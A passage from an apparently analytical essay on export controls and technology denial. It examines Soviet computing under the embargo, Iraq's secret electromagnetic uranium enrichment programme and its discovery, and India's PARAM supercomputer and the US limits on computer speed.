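The milling machines served one narrow military purpose, and their manufacturers continued to support them. The Soviet Union had much less success with a whole factory it bought legally. In December 1976 a Japanese company handed over a plant in Yerevan for making plated-wire memory, a type of computer memory that the company stopped producing that year. The plant could make 120 million bits a year, but in its first 18 months it made fewer than eight million, less than 5 per cent of its capacity for that period. The CIA attributed the shortfall to the poor quality of Soviet metals rather than to the Japanese equipment.

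### How much the embargo mattered

Maurice Mountain, who had directed the US Defense Department's work on export controls, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. That figure is the size of the whole lead, not just the part the controls caused, and Mountain had an interest in showing that they worked. In 1981 the economist Philip Hanson concluded only that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military capabilities.

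Lind and Mastanduno, who report both estimates, argue that the Soviet economy did more damage than the embargo. A factory manager's career depended on meeting production quotas, which a new process put at risk. Central planners allocated parts, so engineers often could not get unusual ones. By the time a ministry had copied a Western plant, the technology was outdated. In Hanson's study of the chemical industry, one group of Soviet managers made British suppliers expand an instruction to open a valve until it specified using both hands and making three turns anticlockwise.

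East Germany was under the same embargo, but the CIA found that its circuit boards were close to Western quality. This suggests that local skill made a large difference, though East German engineers could also get Western technology more easily than Soviet engineers could, through West Germany.

The evidence conflicts on how much the embargo contributed to the Soviet lag. The United States relaxed its controls in 1969 and tightened them again about ten years later, and Levin and colleagues argue that the persistence of the gap throughout points to internal causes. But the US Defense Department, using documents from a Soviet defector, calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. The department wanted stricter controls, so it had reason to stress the harm. Lind and Mastanduno cite its calculation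 to show that technology got through the embargo, but it also weakens their argument about absorption. If stolen technology halved the lead, Soviet industry must have been able to use much of it, and a tighter embargo would have had more effect. Most likely, the controls delayed Soviet electronics by a few years, mainly in areas where Soviet industry could have used the technology it was denied, and the economic system accounts for most of the remaining lag.

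### Why China may be different

Lind and Mastanduno argue that China evades controls much as the Soviet Union did, but makes far better use of what it gets. For decades Beijing required foreign investors to share technology, and Chinese companies had to compete in world markets. China now supplies about 80 per cent of the world's solar cell exports and 80 per cent of its lithium-ion batteries. Lind and Mastanduno also point to the Chinese company Huawei's recovery after American sanctions, and conclude that controls may even speed up Chinese innovation. Galeev and Sastry add that China recruits engineers from leading foreign chip companies, while the Soviet Union rarely gained access to such people.

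A defender of controls can draw the opposite conclusion from this argument. Gustafson (1981), in *Selling the Russians the Rope?*, found that the stronger Soviet skills were in a field, the more the country could learn from foreign technology. By the same logic, a skilled target loses more from each machine it cannot buy. Denying computers to a factory that would have misused them achieves little, but China would use them well, so withholding them achieves more. The defender could add that leaks are a reason to enforce the rules better, for example with the registry of advanced chips that Galeev and Sastry favour.

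The same skill also helps the target build replacements, so denial becomes less valuable over time. Lind and Mastanduno accept that chokepoint controls work best early, before the target has adapted. But they expect the rivalry with China to last for decades, while a defender of the controls may care most about a lead over the next few years. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how long the advantage has to last.

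### The four tests

The Soviet Union clearly wanted Western computers, since it negotiated for licences, bought what it could and stole much of the rest.

The evidence that the embargo changed the course of Soviet computing is weak. It helps to explain why the Soviet Union copied IBM's machines without a licence, but the decision to follow a Western design also came from domestic failures, and the British and German alternatives failed partly for lack of money. The embargo is more likely to have redirected Soviet designers towards parallel computing, though Soviet security rules and weak chip factories also pushed them towards it.

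Both routes worked well enough for the armed forces but poorly for the wider economy. The Soviet Union did not get the large numbers of reliable computers it needed to modernise its industry.

The copies were easy for the United States to follow. Holland (1969), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 3, No. 6*, a RAND publication, presented concrete evidence of Soviet machines compatible with the System/360 in the same year that Moscow made its final choice. American analysts could then predict fairly well what would come next from IBM's product line. Copying also kept the Soviet bloc dependent on IBM, and the CIA expected the bloc to need more espionage as IBM moved its software into proprietary microcode. The parallel machines were harder to restrain because no Western safeguards applied to them. American analysts knew about many of these machines, but Soviet researchers had published little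 in the West about the algorithms that made them useful. The CIA also reported that Soviet officials limited access to computers because they feared computers would loosen the state's hold on information.

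## Iraq's hidden uranium enrichment programme

American analysts could follow most of what Soviet computer designers were doing, but they missed an Iraqi nuclear programme that employed thousands of people for most of a decade. They missed it largely because Iraqi scientists had chosen a method that the United States had abandoned after the Second World War. This is the clearest known case of a state losing one route to a technology and taking another that outsiders could not see.

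A nuclear weapon needs either plutonium, which reactors produce, or uranium consisting mostly of the light form uranium-235. Natural uranium contains less than 1 per cent uranium-235, and raising that share is called enrichment. In 1976 Iraq bought a research reactor, Osirak, from France. As a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Iraq had promised not to build nuclear weapons and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check its nuclear material. Israel nevertheless concluded that the reactor would make plutonium for bombs, and wrecked it in an air strike on 7 June 1981, shortly before it was due to start.

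Albright, who took part in the later inspections, describes what Iraq did next in *Iraq’s Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (1997). Its leaders decided to replace the reactor, to develop enrichment as well, and to keep secret any work outside the inspection system. They soon realised that they could not buy another reactor. A review later in 1981 recommended electromagnetic separation, which had produced uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. This method gives uranium atoms an electric charge and sends them past powerful magnets, which deflect light and heavy atoms by different amounts so that operators can collect them separately (Wisconsin Project, *Iraq’s Nuclear Weapon Program Profile*).

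The Iraqi reviewers liked the method because the United States had declassified much of it and because the main equipment was not on any export control list. Large, static machines also suited inexperienced engineers better than machines that spin at high speed. The reviewers knew that the method would take years to develop, need a lot of money and labour, and waste uranium.

### What inspectors found in 1991

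After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to declare its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes and give them up. Davis and Kay (1992), who both took part in the nuclear inspections, describe them in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*. One of the sites was Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, which the coalition had thought during the war might be a centrifuge or missile plant. An American aircraft diverted from another mission hit the largest building with a few rockets, and reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people carrying equipment out. This convinced the coalition that the site mattered, and bombers destroyed it along with a matching site at Ash Sharqat.

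Inspectors at the site could rule out missiles and centrifuges. The layout and the enormous power supply suggested electromagnetic separation, and a defector claimed to have worked on a huge project of that kind. The Iraqis kept moving the equipment. On 28 June 1991 a team arrived without warning at a military transport compound. Davis and Kay believe this was the first no-notice inspection anywhere. Guards refused to let the team in but allowed a few inspectors to climb a water tower, and from there they saw about a hundred trucks leaving by the back. Inspectors drove around the compound and photographed the convoy while Iraqi security men shot at them. Under pressure from the UN, Iraq then declared its enrichment work.

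Davis and Kay estimate that the whole weapons programme was worth perhaps $5–10 billion and employed about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. Albright says only that the enrichment effort cost "more than $1 billion". Davis and Kay's figure also covers weapon design, but it may still be too high. They put Tarmiya at $2–3 billion, while an Iraqi document that Albright cites budgets about $165 million for the site's buildings and power supply, excluding the separating machines.

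### Why nobody was looking for it

In June 1983, a year after the research began, an American intelligence assessment called *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* reported "no identifiable nuclear weapon program in Iraq". Its analysts noticed that Iraq was paying more attention to secrecy, but they thought only a reactor offered much chance of producing bomb material by the early 1990s. They considered laser enrichment and dismissed it. The declassified text, which has many redactions, does not mention electromagnetic separation.

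Outside experts had also dismissed the method, and Davis and Kay recall that some still found it hard to believe after inspectors had begun to uncover the programme. These experts had judged the method by the American machines of the 1940s and had not allowed for modern electronics and computer controls. It was inefficient, as Iraq's own results would show, but they were wrong to assume that this would stop every state from using it. A state that cannot get the best method will choose among the others, and its choice may look irrational to people who have always had the best one.

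The inspection system had a similar gap, because the IAEA checked only the nuclear material that a state had declared. Its inspectors regularly visited the reactors at Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, while the secret work went on elsewhere on the same site. The agency could call for special inspections but never had, and no treaty member had asked for one in Iraq. The agency also refused, as a matter of policy, to work with intelligence services. Because the equipment was not on any control list, Iraq's suppliers did not have to apply for licences that might have alerted their governments.

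Politics may have made governments less curious about Iraq's nuclear programme. Davis and Kay mention that the United States favoured Iraq in its war with Iran, and that the IAEA was annoyed with Israel after its raid on the Osirak reactor.

At least one outsider correctly guessed what Iraq was doing. In spring 1979 an Iraqi engineer visited CERN, the European particle physics laboratory in Geneva, and asked detailed questions about an unusual magnet used in an experiment there. Andre Gsponer, a physicist working on that experiment, concluded that Iraq wanted to enrich uranium, and named Iraq in a 1980 paper on the dangers of the technique. In *The origin of Iraq's nuclear weapons program*, Erkman, Gsponer and colleagues (2008) infer that Western governments knew about the programme and found it politically useful. The bombing campaign suggests that they did not know, since a coalition that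 knew what Tarmiya was would be unlikely to have left the bombing of the site to a diverted aircraft.

### What sent Iraq down this route

Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, who led the programme, told inspectors that it could not have gone ahead without the Israeli attack. He also complained to them that nobody had punished Israel, so he had a reason to blame the attack. The engineer he had sent to CERN was asking about magnets two years before the raid, and Albright reports that related research in Iraq began in the 1970s. Erkman and colleagues therefore call the idea that the effort began only after the bombing "not plausible".

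Braut-Hegghammer (2011) concluded from new Iraqi sources in *Revisiting Osirak* that the raid triggered a secret weapons programme that had not existed before, but forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. According to USC Dornsife, the same study called Iraq's earlier pursuit of a weapons capability "both directionless and disorganized". The two claims are compatible if the research preceded the raid and the political decision followed it. Messmer (2024), in *Why Israel should be wary of a strike on Iran's nuclear programme*, cites the raid as a warning against attacking Iran.

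The effect of bombing the Osirak reactor has to be separated from the effect of suppliers' refusals to sell, because only the refusals were technology denial. American analysts thought in 1983 that France could rebuild Osirak in one to three years. If they were right, the bombing alone did not end Iraq's reactor route. The route ended because Iraq could not find anyone to sell it a replacement.

The influence of export controls on Iraq's choice of enrichment method is harder to establish. Iraqi officials told inspectors that they had decided against gaseous diffusion, the main American method after 1945, partly because buying the supplies would have attracted attention. But Albright found that Iraq worked on diffusion as its second option until 1987 or 1988, then cut it back because it was going badly. Still, the control lists probably made electromagnetic separation more attractive. exportcontrols.info's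 *EMIS Procurement* (2003) names the unlisted equipment as one reason for the choice.

Iraq also had reasons for choosing electromagnetic separation that were unrelated to foreign controls. The method uses a great deal of power, and Iraq had cheap electricity, including hydroelectric capacity that was often idle. Jaffar said the government also expected enrichment to give Iraq useful industrial skills. He had trained as a particle physicist in Britain and worked at CERN, where accelerators use similar beams and magnets. Under the same controls, a different leader might have chosen another method. In 1987 a rival group, which thought the electromagnetic work was too slow, left Jaffar's organisation and took up gas centrifuges.

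The raid and the lack of a replacement therefore explain why Iraq turned away from reactors and worked in secret. Jaffar's background and the cheap power probably explain the choice of electromagnetic separation at least as well as the control lists do.

### A slow and unfinished route

Iraq first separated uranium in January 1986 and contracted for the Tarmiya plant in 1987. When the war began, it had installed only eight of the plant's 90 planned machines. In their best month, they produced at about 5 per cent of their intended rate. Albright calculates that the whole electromagnetic programme made only about 1,300 grams of low-enriched uranium, which is useless for a bomb, and virtually no highly enriched uranium.

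| Route to bomb material | Main obstacle | Position in January 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Imported reactor | Israeli raid, then no replacement for sale | Given up |
| Secret home-built reactor | Enrichment looked more promising | Low priority since the late 1980s |
| Gaseous diffusion | Poor progress | Low priority since 1987–88 |
| Electromagnetic separation | Unreliable machines | About 1,300 g of low-enriched uranium |
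| Gas centrifuges | Lack of expertise before German engineers helped | A few years from a working plant |
| Diverting inspected reactor fuel | Delays | Months behind schedule |

Early estimates put the programme closer to success than later analysis did. Davis and Kay estimated that Iraq was 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb. Albright later reviewed the programme's monthly progress reports and concluded that the earliest possible date was 1992 if Iraq had obtained partly enriched uranium to start from, and mid-1993 if it had not. Because the machines kept breaking down, the true dates would probably have been at least a year or two later. According to exportcontrols.info, the programme still needed more imports to continue and expand when the UN imposed an embargo in August 1990.

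That same month, after invading Kuwait, Iraq's leaders ordered scientists to take highly enriched uranium from reactor fuel under IAEA inspection and turn it into a weapon within six months. The order showed how little they could rely on the hidden route. Nine years after Iraq switched to enrichment, seizing inspected fuel was still its fastest way to a bomb.

It is less clear whether the switch delayed Iraq. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, doubts that the raid caused a substantial delay, partly because the reactor was poorly equipped to make plutonium. Iraqi scientists had estimated in 1979 that Osirak could make at most 2 kilograms of plutonium a year. Unofficial French estimates were about twice as high and Israeli ones about four times as high, so the length of any delay depends heavily on which estimate is right.

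### Kemp's argument about the gas centrifuge

The electromagnetic plants were huge and used a lot of power, so they stayed hidden mainly because nobody expected them. A gas centrifuge plant is much harder to find, even for people looking for one. Centrifuges spin uranium as a gas at very high speed, which pushes the heavier atoms towards the wall. Kemp's 2014 study rests on the claim that nearly all states could build the basic 1960s design without foreign help or any material that export controls can restrict.

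A centrifuge plant can be far smaller than a diffusion plant. The wartime diffusion plant at Oak Ridge in Tennessee employed 12,000 people at its peak and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. The blog post *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) quotes Kemp, who writes that a centrifuge plant able to supply one bomb a year would fit in a high-school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator, and that it might cost as little as $20 million.

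A centrifuge plant is hard to detect from outside. According to *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008), it uses about as much power per square metre as an average food services building, or about a sixtieth of what a diffusion plant uses. It looks like an ordinary industrial building and leaks so little gas that sensors more than a few kilometres away cannot pick it up. Inspectors therefore have to know roughly where the plant is before they can find it. Declared plants are a problem too, because a country can convert one from making reactor fuel to making weapons material within days.

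In the MIT News interview *3 Questions*, Kemp says he studied 21 centrifuge programmes and questioned technical directors from nearly a dozen nations. He concludes that the technical barrier gradually disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, reports the central result that 13 of the 20 states that built enrichment plants did so without outside help. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) gives a slightly different count of 14 countries that acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources.

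Kemp also relies on secret government studies from the 1960s, some of which the National Security Archive (2012) has published. In 1960 Union Carbide, a contractor for the US Atomic Energy Commission, judged that building a small hidden centrifuge plant "would not be too difficult". It estimated that an advanced industrial country would need about five years, and a non-industrial country about eight years and foreign help. The company then assigned a team of no more than 15 people to try the technology, and they had a group of connected centrifuges, developed from a Soviet design, working within 15 months.

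The studies also contain evidence against Kemp's argument. In 1964 Union Carbide raised its estimate for advanced countries to eight years and concluded that non-industrial countries could not develop centrifuges on their own. Kemp answers that these countries have become far more capable since then, while the required technology has stayed the same.

A bigger weakness is that some of the countries that managed alone, such as Italy and Sweden, were rich industrial states that never built nuclear weapons. Several states that wanted them, or were suspected of wanting them, used outside help. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist, copied centrifuge designs from the European company Urenco for Pakistan, and later sold parts and blueprints to Iran and Libya. Iraq's centrifuge work struggled until German engineers joined it. These states may have taken help simply because it was available, and might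 have managed without it. But their choices suggest that working alone would have been slower or riskier.

### What export controls can still do

Kemp accepts much of this. According to Jenkins, he agrees that controls make a state's task harder by forcing it to develop centrifuges on its own, and that they limit how good its machines can be. In the MIT News interview, Kemp adds that controls worsen the difficulties of states that run research badly, namely Libya and possibly Iraq. He disagrees about emphasis and would put more effort into addressing demand, meaning the security threats and the prestige that lead states to seek nuclear weapons.

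Defenders of controls can reply that delaying a weapons programme gives governments more time for diplomacy. Libya had bought Khan's equipment but had not built a bomb when Britain and the United States persuaded it to dismantle the programme.

Controls can also expose a programme, because buyers have to approach companies and middlemen who may report them. Even fear of exposure can slow a programme. Iraq turned down an offer from Khan because it suspected a trap, and exportcontrols.info reports that Iraq made some equipment itself because it worried about attracting attention.

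In practice, detection has often failed. Inspectors found plenty of controlled centrifuge materials in Iraq, which Davis and Kay describe as a "glaring failure of materials and technology control". Iran ran its centrifuge programme in secret for more than 15 years, with Khan's help, before a group outside government exposed it in 2002. If governments often miss a state that is buying controlled goods, they are even less likely to catch one that builds simple centrifuges from ordinary materials. Controls therefore work best against states that are in a hurry or have weak industries, and they become less useful as more states learn to make what they need themselves.

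### How inspection changed

Before 1991, IAEA inspectors mainly checked that declared material was where it should be. After the discovery of Iraq's programme, they also had to check whether a state had declared everything. In 1992 the agency's board reaffirmed its right to inspect undeclared sites. When the agency tried to use this right in North Korea in 1993, the country refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, agreed in 1992 to control goods with both nuclear and civilian uses, which closed part of the gap that Iraq had exploited.

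The main reform was the Additional Protocol of 1997. States that accept it must report much more about their nuclear industry and give inspectors access to more places. Inspectors can also take environmental samples, which may reveal traces of undeclared work. But the protocol is voluntary. Iran signed it in 2003 and followed it for a while without ratifying it.

Iraq came under what Albright calls the most stringent nuclear inspection programme ever instituted. The inspections were meant to catch any attempt to build a bomb before it succeeded, though not to find every laboratory experiment. The monitoring ended in December 1998, when the inspectors left. In 2002 American intelligence agencies mistakenly concluded that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme, and Albright wrote of "deep concern" that it was making steady progress. Investigators found no sign of a restarted programme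 after the American-led invasion of 2003. RFE/RL quotes a speaker at the presentation of an official inquiry, who said the intelligence agencies had relied on assumptions based on what they saw in 1991. The agencies had overlooked a large programme before, so a lack of evidence no longer reassured them.

### How far denial explains the switch

Iraq clearly meets the first test if the denied item is the reactor, because it had bought one and then tried to replace it. It is less certain whether Iraq already wanted a bomb, and Davis and Kay write that its real intentions at Osirak remain unknown.

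Iraq did switch from reactors to uranium enrichment, but the denial of technology was only one of the causes. France and Italy were willing to sell Iraq much of what it asked for until 1981, when an air raid interrupted the reactor project. The case is therefore better evidence of how a state responds when it loses a capability by force and then cannot buy a replacement than of what export controls do alone.

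The new route had not worked by 1991. Albright thinks Iraq could have solved its technical problems with enough time and money if it had not invaded Kuwait, so the route failed partly because the war interrupted the work.

The fourth test gives the clearest result. The programme was far harder for other governments to see than a French-built reactor with IAEA inspections and French staff on site. It needed imports, so those governments could have restrained it if they had known it existed. Secrecy may also have weakened the Iraqi leadership's control. Khidhir Hamza, a senior Iraqi nuclear official, said that in 1989 the electromagnetic team made a tiny amount of more highly enriched uranium as a trick to silence its critics. Albright finds this consistent with the production records, which show only one sudden batch.

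Once inspectors knew what to look for, plants as large as Tarmiya became much harder to hide. A small centrifuge plant, unlike a large data centre for training AI, uses too little power to attract attention, so finding one still depends on informants, suppliers' records or inspectors with wide rights of access.

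## India's refused supercomputer and the rise of clusters

India responded openly when the United States denied it technology. In the late 1980s its government wanted supercomputers from the American company Cray Research, and officials in Washington feared that Indian scientists would use them to design nuclear weapons and missiles. India built its own machine, PARAM, out of many small processors, exhibited it abroad and sold it to foreign universities. American officials therefore knew about PARAM, but they lacked the control over its users and the record of its calculations that they would have had with a Cray.

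### What the United States refused

Accounts of the episode differ partly because India negotiated for two Crays and received only one.

The Indian government asked for a two-processor Cray X-MP/24 supercomputer for weather forecasting, and argued with Washington over how to keep weapons scientists away from it. By late 1986, according to The Christian Science Monitor, many people believed that Washington had dropped its demands for American operators and surprise inspections, which India saw as an infringement of its sovereignty. In March 1987 President Reagan told Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi, in a letter published by the National Security Archive, that the safeguards agreement was satisfactory. But the United States would release only the one-processor X-MP/14. India accepted it that October, for $20 million according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*.

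In a written answer to the upper house of parliament, *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U. S. A* (Rajya Sabha, 1987), a minister said that both models used identical processors and that the smaller one met India's needs. But in a reply to Reagan, also published by the National Security Archive, Gandhi hoped for a quick upgrade "to fully meet our requirements".

The other Cray was for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. The Pentagon vetoed such sales under Reagan, but in December 1990 the White House announced that President Bush had approved several long-delayed computer exports to Brazil, India and China, with strict safeguards (Fitzwater, 1990). The announcement named no buyers, but it probably covered the Bangalore sale, because two years of argument over that sale's safeguards followed. *Unable to Buy a Cray, India Builds Its Own Supercomputers* (Halan, 1993) reports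 that Washington wanted to station Cray employees at the institute and India refused. India pulled out in December 1992. *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* (Auerbach, 1993) describes the finished $10 million computer on the floor of Cray's Wisconsin factory, where engineers used it to test spare parts.

The United States therefore refused to sell India the X-MP/24, sold it the X-MP/14 under guard, and offered the Bangalore machine only on conditions that India would not accept.

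### How India built PARAM

India had finished PARAM more than a year before newspapers in 1993 linked it to the collapse of the Bangalore sale. Patnaik's *High Performance Computing in India and Far-East* dates the decision to build a supercomputer to 1987, and says the main motives were the delays over the weather Cray and a belief that Indian scientists could build one themselves. In August 1988 the government set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) and gave it three years and 375 million rupees. Patnaik converts this to $12 million, but at the 1988 exchange rate it was worth about twice as much.

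C-DAC linked many slow processors instead of designing a fast one. It chose the transputer, a chip from the British company Inmos with built-in links for exchanging data with other chips. The chip was English and therefore outside the American embargo, a former Indian space official recalls in Geospatial World's *How US sanctions spurred India to develop high-performance computing*. C-DAC showed a 64-processor prototype in Zurich in 1990 and delivered the full 256-processor PARAM 8000 in August 1991.

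In theory, each transputer could perform 4.25 million floating-point operations per second (megaflops), or about 1,090 megaflops for the whole machine. Real programs ran at 100 to 200 megaflops because processors spent much of their time waiting for data or for each other.

C-DAC soon found the transputer too weak. In the PARAM 8600, it used Intel's i860 for calculations and kept transputers to pass messages. The PARAM 9000 used SuperSparc processors, also an American design. India could now build supercomputers without an American supercomputer licence, but it still imported the chips.

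### PARAM compared with a Cray

Auerbach reported that the latest PARAM was 28 times more powerful than the Cray that India had agreed to buy, and cost $350,000 instead of $10 million. The comparison overstates PARAM's advantage. Halan gives the PARAM 8600 a peak speed of 6,000 megaflops. Dividing that by 28 gives about 214 megaflops for the Cray, which suggests that the claim compares theoretical peaks. A PARAM 8600 with 16 processors had a peak of about 960 megaflops but sustained only 100 to 200. If the largest version sustained the same share of its peak, it would have run at roughly 600 to 1,200 megaflops, or three to six times the Cray's peak. Even that estimate is probably too high, because large parallel machines usually waste more of their capacity than small ones. The Cray was also 11-year-old technology by then, and Auerbach noted that the best new Crays were far more powerful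 than PARAM.

The low price also left out the cost of development and of new software. Down To Earth's *High tech competition* (1993) reports that PARAM took 370 million rupees and 300 person-years to develop, while an advanced Cray cost up to 300 million rupees. Buyers then had to adapt their programs to run on many processors.

PARAM did some jobs well. An eight-processor PARAM processed a satellite radar image in 40 minutes, a job that had taken the Indian space agency eight hours on an older computer. Its performance in weather forecasting is disputed. Lokesh Bhasin, who had worked on moving programs from the weather Cray to PARAM, said the results were inexact and the speed was unstable. C-DAC's director, V. P. Bhatkar, replied that the programs had been written for a Cray and that PARAM still met the benchmarks. Bhasin had since joined Cray's parent company, so both men had a product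 to defend. *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996) reports this exchange, and also that India's main nuclear research centre was planning to buy a Cray. The centre had built its own parallel computers, but its head of computing said they would need modification for high-speed jobs.

### A new competitor or a successful delay

Lisa Kjaer, who handled trade affairs for Cray in Washington, complained that the American government had "essentially created competition" for its own manufacturers. But PARAM was never much of a rival outside India. Down To Earth reported 20 sales at home and four abroad by October 1993. Two of the four went to a Russian institute and the others to universities in Canada and Germany. Three years later Martin and Raghuram counted 30 sales, still only four of them abroad. By comparison, Cray had sold about 240 supercomputers by 1990.

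Gary Milhollin, director of the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, took the opposite view: "The fact that India had to develop its own supercomputer vindicates our policy." He added that someone's ability to make a pistol is no reason to sell him an assault rifle. In The Washington Post (1990), Milhollin had accepted that a country could build its first atomic bomb without a supercomputer, but argued that computing made it much easier to design better warheads. He cited a government estimate that the explosive part of a 1955 weapon took about 180 physical tests to design, while that of a modern one took fewer than five.

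The two sides also disagreed about the value of safeguards. Cray's officials pointed out that the weather centre had turned away aeronautical engineers who wanted to use its Cray for a fighter aircraft and missiles. Milhollin had already argued in 1990 that inspectors could not reliably recognise forbidden work, because the calculations for an aircraft and a missile are basically the same. A guard could keep known weapons scientists out, but could not easily tell what an approved user's equations were for. If Milhollin was right, the United States lost little information when India used PARAM instead.

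Milhollin was right that denial set India back, since India spent more than the price of an advanced Cray and took three years to build a machine that was harder to use. But the benefit to the United States did not last. In 1998, just after India tested nuclear weapons, Tech Monitor reported that American officials had approved the delivery of a much faster IBM supercomputer to a research centre in Bangalore, which could now use it to simulate weapons with data from the tests.

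### Limits on the speed of single machines

The United States decided which computers needed a licence largely by their speed. It first measured speed in megaflops, or millions of floating-point operations per second. From the early 1990s it used millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which also counted other kinds of calculation and adjusted for the size of the numbers the computer handled. The rating came from a formula applied to the hardware, so officials did not have to test the machine on real work.

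Ordinary computers kept reaching the US export limit meant for supercomputers. By 1993, the threshold of 195 MTOPS was blocking sales of office workstations, according to *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (Johnston, 1998). In 1996 the US government sorted countries into four groups by risk, with India, China and Russia in the third.

| Date | Licence needed for exports to India, China or Russia above |
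|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS |
| 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS |
| 1996 | 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian ones |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS |
| March 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS |

The 1996 limits drew on a study for the Commerce and Defense departments, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*. They argued that controls on fast computers made sense only under three conditions:

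- important military problems had to require such computers,
- countries of concern had to be capable of working on those problems, and
- governments had to be able to control the machines.

A sensible threshold therefore lay between the speed of the fastest computer that governments could no longer control and the lowest speed that an important military task required.

Goodman and colleagues judged how controllable a computer was by practical features, such as its size, the number sold, the number of dealers and how easily a buyer could upgrade it. They concluded that machines of up to 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already uncontrollable in 1995, and expected this threshold to reach about 7,500 by 1997 and more than 16,000 before 2000. Important military applications clustered at about 7,000 and 10,000 MTOPS. The gap between the threshold and the computing power these applications needed was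 therefore narrow and likely to close within a few years.

*Export Controls* (1998), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress, found no empirical support for the claim that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were uncontrollable. It concluded that countries such as India could not readily buy computers of even 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions. The Stanford study had also not assessed what those countries could do with fast computers, because the government had too little information. The government had raised the limits anyway, and the number of computer export licences fell from 395 in 1995 to 42 in 1997.

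In a follow-up study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998) found that controls were "still viable, although much weaker than in the past". They struggled to find a military task that was extremely important, within a rival's abilities and dependent on a computer that governments could still control. The Commerce Department's press release, reproduced in *HPC Report* (Young, 1998), listed the ability to network smaller systems among the reasons that control had become harder.

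### Clusters above the limit

A cluster is a group of ordinary computers that are networked to work on one problem. The 1995 study had considered clusters only briefly and recommended more research on them. Five years later, clusters were the main objection to the export control system. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that a single machine needed a licence above 28,000 MTOPS, while people had already built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from parts that anyone could buy. GAO therefore called the controls ineffective. The report includes photographs of two clusters, one at Clemson University in South Carolina and one at a research centre in India.

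The government had set the new limit just above the 26,000 MTOPS of an eight-processor computer that it expected to be widely available in early 2001. It did not take clusters into account. GAO counted 172 relevant military uses that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, but the government's report to Congress discussed only 22 of them.

GAO's comparison of 70,000 with 28,000 could be misleading, because MTOPS ratings largely ignore memory and the connections between processors. A cluster with a high rating could therefore still be slow at a particular task. GAO reported that the real performance of machines could differ from their ratings by a factor of two, and that the ratings were even less accurate for clusters.

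### What Amdahl's law implies for clusters

Amdahl's law, the formula applied earlier to Soviet parallel computers, means that extra processors shorten only the part of a task that can run in parallel. A task that is 95 per cent parallel runs about 17 times faster on 100 processors than on one (1 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95/100)), and a task that is 99 per cent parallel runs about 50 times faster. Adding processors without limit would raise these figures only to 20 and 100, because the sequential part would still take as long as before.

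Suppose that a cluster has 100 processors of 700 MTOPS each, making 70,000 in all, and that a single computer at the licence limit has eight processors of 3,500 MTOPS each. If the ratings measure each processor's useful speed, Amdahl's law gives these results:

| Share of the task that is parallel | Useful speed of the 70,000 MTOPS cluster | Useful speed of the 28,000 MTOPS computer |
|---|---|---|
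| 90% | 6,400 | 16,500 |
| 95% | 11,800 | 20,700 |
| 99% | 35,200 | 26,200 |
| 99.9% | 63,700 | 27,800 |

The cluster is faster only when more than about 98 per cent of the work is parallel. Amdahl's law does not count the time processors spend exchanging data. If these exchanges take 1 per cent of the time one processor would need for the whole job, the cluster's speed on the task that is 99 per cent parallel falls from 35,200 to about 23,400, and the single computer is again faster.

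Clusters could therefore take over tasks that divide into nearly independent pieces. Someone trying to break a code can give each processor its own batch of keys to test. Many physics simulations repeat a calculation with different random numbers, and PARAM handled these well. In a weather forecast, however, each patch of the atmosphere affects its neighbours, so processors have to exchange results at every step. The Indian space agency had this problem with radar images when it tried parallel computers at two other Indian laboratories before PARAM. Traffic between processors slowed those machines, much as slow links between sites slow the training of an AI model spread across them.

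Even so, clusters could be made to suit more tasks. Programmers could rewrite software to reduce the sequential part, and buyers could get faster networks. Engineers with more computing power also usually took on bigger problems, in which the parallel part often grows faster than the rest. But buyers needed skilled staff as well as hardware. Officials at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory told GAO that clusters were harder to operate than to build, because without a manufacturer's software, people had to schedule jobs and move data by hand.

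### What became of the thresholds

In January 2001 President Clinton raised the limit again and said he would rather end the controls because no meaningful standard remained. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) explains that a 1998 law required him to keep the controls. In 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing that law. New desktop computers reached 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS by 2004, at least 30 times the supercomputer threshold of 1992. In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, the looser group that succeeded CoCom, replaced MTOPS with a measure based on floating-point speed. GAO had already warned that none of three alternative measures then under review would solve the problem of clusters.

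### Whether denial redirected India

India wanted the Crays enough to negotiate for years, accept a smaller model than it had asked for and agree to buy a second machine.

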